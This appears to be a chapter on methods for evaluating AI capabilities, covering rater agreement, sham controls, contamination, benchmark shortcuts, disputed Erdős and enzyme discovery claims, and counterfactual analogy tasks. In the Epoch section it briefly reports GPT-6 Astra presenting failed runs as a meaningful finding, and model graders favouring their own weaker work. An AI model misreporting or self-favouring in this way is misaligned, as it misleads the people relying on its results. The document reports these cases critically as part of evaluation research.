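In pair B, each rater labels 85 of the 100 comments "insightful", so chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and kappa is 0.055 ÷ 0.255, or about 0.22. Both pairs agreed on 80 comments, but pair B would have agreed on about 75 by chance. Reporting only "80% agreement" hides this difference. With three or more raters, the simplest solution is to calculate kappa for every pair and report all the values.

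A low kappa on the practice comments usually means the raters understand the guide differently. They can discuss the cases they disagreed on, and the assessor can rewrite the guide before the real test begins.

Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong. The Chapmans' clinicians would have scored well on it, because most of them reported the same unfounded links. Raters who all associate fluent prose with deep thought will agree that fluent prose is deep. Only the sham comments can expose a mistake that all the raters make.

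### Discrimination and threshold

Suppose some raters are enthusiasts about AI and others are sceptics. The enthusiasts see insight in 80% of the new model's comments and 60% of the sham comments. The sceptics see insight in 40% of the model's comments and 20% of the sham ones. Although the enthusiasts see insight more often overall, the difference between the model's comments and the sham comments is 20 percentage points for both groups.

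Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint sounds or shapes, separates a rater's sensitivity from the rater's threshold, which these percentages mix together. It assumes that each comment gives the rater a weaker or stronger impression of insight, and that the rater says "insightful" when the impression passes the threshold. The impressions from the new model's comments form one bell curve and those from the sham comments form another. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the middles of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is measured from the point halfway between the two middles.

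Both follow from the hit rate H, here the share of the new model's comments that a rater calls insightful, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sham comments that the rater calls insightful:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a percentage into the position on the standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, the middle of the curve, and z(80%) is about 0.84.

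| | Enthusiasts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 80% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate F | 60% | 20% |
| z(H) | 0.84 | −0.25 |
| z(F) | 0.25 | −0.84 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Threshold c | −0.55 | +0.55 |

The two groups are equally good at telling the new model's comments from the sham ones. They differ only in how strong an impression they need before calling a comment insightful. Arguing more about individual comments would not make them agree, because each group could keep applying its own threshold.

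A d′ of 0.59 is modest. If raters with this sensitivity saw one comment of each kind side by side and chose the more insightful one, they would pick the new model's about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the enthusiasts had also seen insight in 80% of the sham comments, their d′ would have been 0, and their praise for the new model would have carried no information.

The number of comments matters too. For an enthusiast who scores 100 of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around 0.59 runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.0. With only 20 of each, the interval would include zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

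Calling H a hit rate is complicated because the assessor doesn't know whether the new model's comments contain insight into the experiment. In a hearing test, the experimenter knows when there was a sound, but here the assessor knows only that the sham comments lack insight. A positive d′ shows that raters find more of something in the new model's comments. How much of that is insight depends on how well the sham comments match them in every other way. An assessor can do better by including experiments with deliberately planted flaws, because a comment that identifies a planted flaw is clearly a hit.

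The correct threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so neither group's is right in general. A scientist who can check a suggested flaw in a minute loses little by looking at weak suggestions and should use the enthusiasts' threshold. A funding body that cancels experiments because of such comments should be at least as strict as the sceptics.

### The Turing test with ELIZA as a baseline

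In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by conversation alone, with its identity hidden. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test on current models and on ELIZA, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The interrogators, who were students and people recruited online, each chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, and then had to say which was the person. The table gives the share of conversations in which the interrogator picked the machine as the person.

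| Machine | Picked as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a persona | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | 21% |

The persona was a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA served as a sham control. Without it, readers might suspect that GPT-4.5 succeeded because the interrogators were careless. But they picked the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they were clearly paying some attention. They still picked ELIZA, a much simpler program, in almost a quarter of the conversations, perhaps because its curt, evasive replies seemed too unlike those of a helpful chatbot.

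If interrogators couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person at all, they would have picked it as the human half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they must have been responding to a real difference between the two and taking it as evidence that GPT-4.5 was the human.

The test shows that GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a short chat when told what kind of person to be. The test has poor construct validity as a measure of understanding or intelligence. GPT-4o scored about the same as the baseline, ELIZA, even though only GPT-4o can write working programs and explain a legal dispute. Changing only the prompt also doubled GPT-4.5's score.

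### Grading real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. For the first round, in October 2026, it chose 11 tasks from graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each of six models received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help, so nobody could steer it or select a lucky output from several attempts.

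Epoch scored the results against the standards it sets for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. At 65%, a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back, and the missing items may well be the hardest.

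In one of the failures, an AI read too much into the output of other AIs. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models and set their answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

In November Epoch tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached contractor level when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

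The 17-point gap is a good reason to grade real work by hand, because the benchmark index shows almost no difference between the two models. The finding that no model passed any task should be interpreted more cautiously. In the October round, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If an organisation removes tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always make the models look unready. Epoch disclosed the change, so readers can take it into account. Readers also can't infer much about other fields, such as accounting, from one research group's tasks.

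Models grade faster than people, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output to human work that was better by Epoch's standard. This may be because a model applies the same standards when grading a chart as when drawing it. If it didn't detect the clutter while drawing, it probably won't while grading.

More capable models may not be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own work and sometimes increased it. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found a weaker effect. Models with different trained characters scored the same stories and only slightly favoured those from their own character or model family. Both results can be right, because favouring a story by a similar model differs from favouring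 one's own report over a better one.

An assessor who needs an AI grader can choose one from a different developer than the model under test and treat it like any other rater. The grader should score the sham comments too, and the assessor should calculate its kappa with human raters on a sample both have graded.

### Work with no single right reading

In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) object that this approach misses the point of cultural work. They draw on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and give three reasons. First, a text has meaning only in a context, so reading *Huckleberry Finn* today is a different experience from reading it in nineteenth-century America. Second, several readings can be valid at once, because communities have different values. Third, ambiguity is often part of what makes a work good, but under a scoring guide it counts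 as noise. Marking a poem right or wrong would be like asking whether *Anna Karenina* is better than *Jane Eyre*. People can argue about that sensibly, but the answer depends on what they assume about novels.

Hiding the source makes the first problem worse. The meaning of a condolence letter depends partly on who wrote it, so a reader who doesn't know the sender can't judge it as the bereaved person would.

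Kommers and colleagues accept that standard tests suit well-defined tasks, where success has a single interpretation. So their objection doesn't apply to the planted flaws, the Lean proofs or most of Epoch's data analysis. For cultural work, it rules out a single score for quality, but blind scoring with sham controls requires only that readers respond differently to the work and to the sham, and readers with different values can do so for different reasons.

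Suppose someone claims that a model can write poems that reward rereading. An assessor could recruit readers from two literary traditions and give them the model's poems mixed with sham poems, made by shuffling lines between poems of the same metre and subject. Each reader reads every poem twice, a week apart, and says whether the second reading brought out anything new. The assessor calculates and reports d′ separately for each tradition instead of averaging the two. If d′ is 1.2 in one and 0 in the other, the poems reward rereading for the first group but not for the second. Readers can disagree completely about what a poem means, because the assessor doesn't score their interpretations.

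Kommers and colleagues recommend that evaluations include people, take account of context and continue over time. A test like this can do the first two, and the assessor can repeat it with new readers. But it can't establish that a poem is great. Anyone claiming that would have to argue for it as critics do, naming the author if the name matters to the reading.

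## Ruling out recall and shortcuts

Blind raters and proof checkers can show that an answer is good, but not how the model arrived at it. A language model with a perfect exam score may know the subject, but it may also have seen the questions in training or learned that the longest option is usually right.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It can occur because developers collect much of their training text from the web, where people post test questions with their answers. Training on a question followed by its solution makes the model more likely to produce that solution when given the question. The model may then reproduce the solution without working anything out, and readers will see what looks like polished reasoning.

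A model with web access can also look up an answer during the test. Contamination checks don't detect this, so the assessor has to turn off web access or log every page the model opens.

Shortcuts are a separate problem from recall, because they work even on questions the model has never seen. For example, BERT used the word "not" as a shortcut in a test of arguments.

### Four checks for contamination

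The weakest check is to search the training data for text that matches the test. A developer can look for any run of, say, 13 words that also appears in a test question, and drop the questions that match. This misses questions that someone has reworded, translated, or given new names and numbers. These variants matter because training on examples similar but not identical to the test items can also raise scores, as Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) note from earlier research in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*. The search can also raise false alarms, since a page may contain the question without the answer. Outsiders can rarely run it, because most companies keep their training data private.

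An outsider can instead write new questions in the style of the old ones and compare the scores. A model that has memorised the old questions should do worse on the new ones. But it will also do worse if the new questions are harder, and if they are easier, they can hide contamination. One way to separate the two is to give both sets to an older model whose training ended before anyone published the old questions. Here is an invented example:

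| | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Older model | 61% | 58% | 3 points |

The older model can't have memorised either set, so its drop suggests that the new questions are slightly harder. That leaves about 9 points that contamination could account for. The margin of error on that figure is about plus or minus 5 points with 1,000 questions in each set, but about 12 with 200, in which case the whole difference could be due to chance. Harder questions may also lower a strong model's score and a weak model's score by different amounts, so it helps to test people on both sets too. Even identical scores on the old and new sets wouldn't rule out interpolation.

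A stronger check uses problems written after the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas did this with their sports report. But a new problem can still have an old solution, since people who set exams reuse ideas, sometimes without knowing it. Developers may also train a model further after the cutoff they announce. And the problems stop being new when the next model comes out.

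The strongest of the four is a private test set, which the assessor never publishes. The organisers of CASP, a long-running competition in predicting protein shapes, similarly score predictions against structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, according to Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench*.

A private test set can still leak. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question the first time anyone uses the test, so the assessor needs either a contract that forbids keeping the questions or a copy of the model to run elsewhere. Even without seeing the questions, a developer can gain an advantage by submitting twenty versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score, which will be partly luck. Secrecy also prevents outside critics from looking for wrong answers in the key or for shortcuts,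 which secret questions can contain as easily as published ones.

### Tests that a word counter can pass

In 2024 Pacchiardi and colleagues tested a very simple program on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, covering subjects such as law, moral judgement and spatial reasoning. The program used logistic regression, which can't follow an argument and only gives each word a weight for each possible answer, adds up the weights of the words in a question, and picks the answer with the highest total. For each benchmark, they trained the program on some of the questions and their correct answers, used others to choose its settings, and tested it on the rest. As inputs, they tried counts of single words, counts of pairs of adjacent words, and measures of readability.

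They scored the program with Cohen's kappa, treating the correct answers as the second rater. Without cues of this kind, kappa should be close to 0. It was above 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks, and consistently above 0.6 on two of them, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial reasoning. On a test with two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.6 corresponds to 80% accuracy.

The shortcuts were there, then, but language models may not have used them. To find out, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared how well 44 models from 11 developers answered the questions that the simple program got right and those it got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the questions the program got right, with moderate statistical support. The evidence was weaker for Anthropic and Aleph Alpha, and there was little or none for the other five developers, though most of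 those had only two models in the comparison.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this is inconclusive, since the questions the program got right may simply have been easier. The program also differs from the models in that it learned its cues from hundreds of answered questions in the same benchmark, whereas a language model would have had to learn them elsewhere, perhaps through contamination. The models are also long out of date, so the figures don't apply to current ones.

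Before using a test, an assessor can run a sham control by giving the test to a system too simple to have the ability. If the simple system does well, a high score from a language model is weak evidence of the ability.

In the test with invented medicines, the assessor might write "a different enzyme" only in questions where the blood level stays the same. A word counter trained on half of the 200 questions would get nearly all the others right, and so could a model that ignored how the medicines work. Rewording the questions so that the same phrases appear whether or not the blood level changes should lower the word counter's score to about 50%. The assessor can also report the model's score on only the questions the word counter gets wrong. The wording of those questions suggests the wrong answer, so a model that relies on it should do badly.

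If a word counter scores no better than chance, that rules out only the cues it can use. A model could still use others, such as the position of the answer. Ranaldi and Zanzotto (2024), in *HANS, are you clever?*, changed the order of the options in four multiple-choice benchmarks and found that performance dropped significantly and that models tended to choose the first positions. Shuffling the options for every question removes position as a cue. Removing subtler cues may require changing the task itself.

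### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

An unsolved problem seems like the ideal test, since there is no answer to memorise, but someone first has to establish that it is unsolved.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in more than 1,000 papers and many letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website and labeling each one "open" or "solved". "Open" meant that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

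In October 2025 a post on X reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had found that someone solved Erdős problem 339 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke then posted about ten problems that were "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

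Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and Bloom hadn't known about them. Weil deleted the post.

"Found solutions" can mean that GPT-5 located them or worked them out. It had only located them, and "previously unsolved" was false on either reading. But some critics overcorrected. Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But the original post about problem 339 had openly credited the solution to earlier work. The claim that the results were new came from Weil's summary.

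Other people made the same mistake in good faith. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used a language model on batches of open problems. Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself and no human had solved before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

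AI has since solved Erdős problems for which nobody has found an earlier solution. Those that Quanta Magazine had reported by early August 2026 include:

| Date (2026) | Problem | Who and with what |
|---|---|---|
| January | 728, on when certain numbers are divisible by others | Barreto and Price, with GPT-5.2 Pro |
| January | Four problems | A Google DeepMind team, with Gemini |
| May | 1196, on sets in which no number divides another | Price, Barreto, Terence Tao and other mathematicians, with AI |
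| May | Nine problems | A second Google DeepMind team's agent |
| May | The unit distance problem | An internal OpenAI model |
| August | Three more problems | OpenAI's Astra |

Google DeepMind's January work gives some idea of how often recall or rediscovery could pass for a new result. The team ran Gemini on 700 problems labelled "open". Gemini found new solutions to four of them and forgotten solutions to nine others, so anyone who trusted the labels would have credited it with 13 new solutions. The May project also published its failures. Its agent solved 9 of the 353 problems it tried, about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

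The unit distance result is the hardest of these to explain as recall. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Mathematicians generally believed the conjecture, but the model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory that no one had successfully applied to the problem. A model that repeated what experts had written would have been wrong. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a human had written it.

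Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark meant to make such comparisons more rigorous. Bloom's list then had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Any benchmark built on these problems needs a fresh literature search for each apparent success, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof even if someone has already published it.

### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen drafts

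A literature search can't find unpublished work, which is the difficulty with a biological discovery that Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* on 23 September 2026.

Anthropic gave about 950 Claude agents a large database of DNA sequences and asked them to find new and interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents spent 21 hours collecting more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

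One report described an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Next to the enzyme's gene are a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic believed that Claude was the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that an infecting virus copies the repeats into short RNA molecules. Nobody knows what the system, called ART, does, and there is no evidence that it can edit genes.

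Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Claude's reported discovery was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. The team had studied the enzymes, which they called "jumbotrons", for four years and had discussed the work with Claude. In an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre said that Claude could read parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions, and that the two findings concern the same genes in the same viruses. He doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took the work, and says he can't tell whether Claude drew on it. He finds it more plausible that people and prior knowledge guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

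Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them. It also quotes Anthropic's technical report on how the work was divided. The search ran "without human intervention", and in the later phase the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

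The point about published work doesn't conflict with Mestre's account, since his team hadn't published. The statement about transcripts does address his worry. If accurate, it rules out the most direct route from his conversations into the model, but it comes from the company whose claim is in dispute, and outsiders can't check it.

The overlap between the findings is limited evidence that the agents drew on the Copenhagen drafts. If the viruses are in databases that both teams could search, two independent searches would find the same genes in the same viruses. One of the agents wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye", and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that many in the field know about these systems. An agent's report would be stronger evidence if it contained something from the drafts that isn't in the DNA, such as the nickname "jumbotron" or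 a mistake in where a gene begins.

Settling the matter would take records from both sides:

- the complete logs of the search, with the prompt, every file and web page the agents opened, and any earlier searches that the team abandoned
- the exact model version, the date its training ended, and the result of searching its training data for the Copenhagen material
- Mestre's dated drafts and his conversations with Claude, to show what his team knew about the repeats and the partner gene, and when

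An independent reviewer could compare these in confidence, to protect research that neither side wants to publish yet. The reviewer could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first mentioned the repeats to Claude. If that model also picked out ART, the find could be explained without leaked drafts. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because an older model may be worse at biology.

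*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises another objection to the word "discovery". Some biologists say that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Logs can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what counts as a discovery. But the other 19 reports would show whether the agents are good at choosing promising leads or just got lucky with ART.

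### When looking it up is the ability

The October 2025 results were good evidence that a model can find solutions already in writing, and recall is no objection to that claim. GPT-5 found solutions that Bloom, who maintained the list of Erdős problems, had missed. Matching a problem to an old paper can take some mathematical skill, because the paper may state the result in other terms or prove something more general without mentioning Erdős.

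Anyone testing this ability should first check which problems have published solutions. An assessor could take 100 problems with solutions in obscure papers and 100 that specialists believe to be open, and ask the model for a reference that solves each one. A model that finds 70 of the solutions and gives false references for two of the open problems would save a mathematician a lot of work. One that finds 90 but also gives 60 false references might waste more time than it saves.

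Most useful work falls between finding a result and creating one. A doctor applies known treatments to a new patient, and the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture used tools that number theorists already had. The assessor should therefore check whether the specific step being claimed was already on record. For the doctor, that step is fitting the treatment to this patient, so having read the textbook doesn't undermine the claim, although having read this patient's discharge letter would.

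The same distinction applies to ART. Suppose Mestre's drafts prove that his team saw the repeats first, and the logs and training data prove that Claude never had access to those drafts. Anthropic would then have to give up the claim that Claude noticed the pattern first, but it would have stronger evidence that Claude can pick an unusual gene arrangement out of a huge database, because a human expert had independently judged the same arrangement worth years of study.

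## Changing the task while keeping the ability it needs

A private test set keeps the exact questions out of a model's training data, but the model may still answer them by interpolating between similar questions. A tester can make this harder by changing a convention that nearly all training text follows. In base 9, for example, you carry at nine instead of ten, so 25 + 36 makes 62 instead of 61. Someone who understands carrying can work this out, though more slowly than usual, while someone who has only memorised sums will write 61.

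Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues named such problems "counterfactual tasks" in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They require the same ability as the original task but use unfamiliar conventions. A model with a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions, while a model whose procedure only fits the usual conventions should do worse on the changed one. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models. The models beat chance on most of the changed tasks, so they had learned something that transfers, but they also seemed to rely partly on procedures that only fit the usual conventions.

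The changed version may also be harder for everyone, since most people would make more mistakes in base 9. People therefore have to take both versions, to show how much the change lowers the scores of someone who has the ability. If people lose 10 points and the model loses 12, we learn little about how the model works, but if people lose none and the model loses 40, it probably depends on the familiar version.

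### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 could solve analogies without training for the task. One test used letter strings. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter in the example moved one place along the alphabet. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 university students on most types of problem.

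Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the alphabet, which appears throughout its training text. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West gave GPT-3 the same kind of problem with a shuffled alphabet, and it did much worse than people. They tested people only to check that the new problems were solvable, not to set a pass mark.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the fullest version of this test. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply when the alphabet changed, most of all with symbols.

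Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices, a test that Webb, Holyoak and Lu had invented for their study so that it could not have been in GPT-3's training data. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid with one entry missing. For example, if the rows are 2 5 6, then 5 6 2, then 6 2 and a blank, the answer is 5. In the original test, the blank is always at the bottom right. In one version, Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random place. In another, they left it at the bottom right and replaced the digits with symbols.

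| | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| Hardest letter strings | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5% | not tested | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrices, blank moved | 77.1% | not tested | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Digit matrices, symbols | 70.4% | not tested | 79.0% | 79.2% |

The letter-string rows average over ordinary and altered alphabets, so they show how far the models were behind people but not how much altering the alphabet lowered scores. The matrix rows do show the effect of each change. When the blank moved, people's scores rose 5.6 points and GPT-4's fell 33.3. When symbols replaced the digits, both fell less than 2 points. GPT-4's performance evidently depended on the blank coming last, where a program that continues text has had the most practice filling one, and not on the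 digits. GPT-4 had interpreted the request correctly, because on a simple matrix it located the blank in all nine positions.

In a third test, GPT-4 and people had to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to another story. GPT-4 got 18 out of 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second. People got 78% right either way. With only 18 stories, this result is weaker than the one from the matrices.

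### One altered problem, step by step

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered the critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* and printed GPT-4's full solution to one problem. The problem uses Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet, which starts with x y l k w b f z t n, goes on with j r q a h v g m, and ends with u o p d i c s e.

The string q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to say what k w b f changes to.

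1. Compare the first two strings. Three letters stay the same and v becomes m.
2. Find v and m in the new alphabet. The order there is v g m, so m comes two places after v.
3. State the rule: replace the last letter with the one two places later.
4. Find f in the new alphabet. The order there is f z t, so the new letter is t.
5. Write the answer, k w b t.

Wrong answers help show how someone approached the problem. Someone who writes k w b m has copied the m without looking for a rule, while an answer of k w b h means they found the rule but applied it in the ordinary alphabet, where h comes two places after f. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports the same mistake in sorting words by an invented alphabet, where some models understood the new order but still sorted by the English one.

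### Was it only the counting?

Webb and colleagues argued that steps 2 and 4 depend on counting positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. GPT-4 might understand the analogy but fail at the counting, so they gave it a tool for writing and running programs. In the problem above, without being told to, GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up each letter's position, found that the last position had changed from 15 to 17, added 2 to the position of f, and read off t.

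| GPT-4's conditions | Altered problems right |
|---|---|
| Gives only the answer | 21.7% |
| Has the tool but is told not to use it | 22.5% |
| Reasons in words before answering | Better than 21.7%, but worse than people |
| Writes and runs programs | 58%, with no reliable difference from people |

The 58% (70 of 120 problems) comes from the 2024 preprint, and the other results come from the published version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025). The second row shows that running the programs made the difference, rather than some other feature of the version with the tool. Hodel and West had put their problems online before GPT-4's training ended, so Webb and colleagues also tried a new alphabet and got nearly the same results.

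The 70 correct answers were spread very unevenly over the six types of problem, each with 20 items:

| What the solver has to do | Right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 19 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 16 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 |
| Put swapped letters back in order | 6 |
| Replace a letter that doesn't belong | 0 |

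Nine of the errors in extending a sequence support the counting explanation. In those cases GPT-4 didn't run a program to measure the gap between the letters, and treated it as one place when it was two.

The two lowest rows are harder to judge. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to put the letters back in alphabetical order, but "swap the second and fourth letters" describes the change equally well and gives a different answer for the next string. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors followed a valid alternative rule, including 16 of the 20 at the bottom of the table. If those answers counted as right, GPT-4's score would be 78%. People's scores would rise too, since about 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell examined also followed an alternative rule.

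Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting argument. They wrote that solving these problems doesn't require working out that b is the sixth letter, only knowing what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet. In their separate test of this, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time. They also objected that the program turns an analogy into arithmetic, since it converts a problem about b f z t into one about 5 6 7 8, a very familiar kind of problem. Webb and colleagues replied that people also solve strange problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 had come up with this approach on its own.

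When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, for gaps of up to two places, it was right only 10.8% of the time. It could find the next letter when asked, but not recognise from two letters that one followed the other. Lewis and Mitchell regard recognising that relation as part of analogical reasoning, while Webb and colleagues consider it a preliminary step that supplies the materials. This is a dispute about construct validity, so more scores on the same problems will not resolve it.

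All three groups found that the GPT models did badly on shuffled alphabets without tools, so anyone making a claim about GPT-4's analogies has to say whether it could run programs. When it could, it usually found the rule and explained it correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it was only repeating analogies from its training text. But the reply covers only letter strings. Solving a digit matrix doesn't require counting when the blank moves, so GPT-4's 33-point loss there still needs another explanation.

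De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) also replicated the original matrix result with Mixtral, a model that anyone can download, in a paper with the same title as the original, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their replication strengthens the result on the familiar version but doesn't show what happens when the blank moves.

### Children and newer models

In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues gave short letter-string problems to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models. The same five problems appeared in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols.

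| | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o looks much better than a child on the ordinary alphabet but worse than a child on the symbols, so its results on the alphabet are a poor guide to its results on the symbols. Claude 3.5 could name a symbol's neighbours about as well as a letter's, but its analogies were still worse with symbols, so trouble finding neighbours doesn't fully explain the drop.

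Stevenson and colleagues put the models at a disadvantage by cutting each answer off after ten words or word fragments, which left no room to work anything out first. Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps a great deal with counting. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six recent models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without these steps and 99.3% of the time with them. On one item, GPT-5.4 failed all 100 tries without the steps and passed all 100 with them.

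This allows an easy new test of the old dispute. If counting was the only obstacle, a current model that reasons in words should match people on shuffled alphabets without running a program. If it still falls well behind, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation looks better. Scores from older models can't replace this test, though *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still quotes those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when it discusses how models solve letter strings.

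Other tests show that familiar patterns can still mislead newer models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares ordinary riddles with altered versions that no longer contain a trick. In the old riddle about a boy whose father dies in a crash, the surgeon who says "I can't operate, he's my son" is the boy's mother. If the riddle were altered to state that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model that answered "the mother" would be following the old version. On the study's altered riddles, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% to 30.1% and GPT-5.4 from 91.1% to 43.5%.

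Those are large drops for models released in 2026, but people who hear a riddle also expect a trick, just as people who read about a stove assumed that it was heating the stew. The models' drop should therefore be compared with people's drop on the same items. It would also help to tell both groups that some of the questions have no trick. A model that recovers after this hint had misjudged what the questioner wanted, while one that still answers "the mother" has probably missed the changed sentence.

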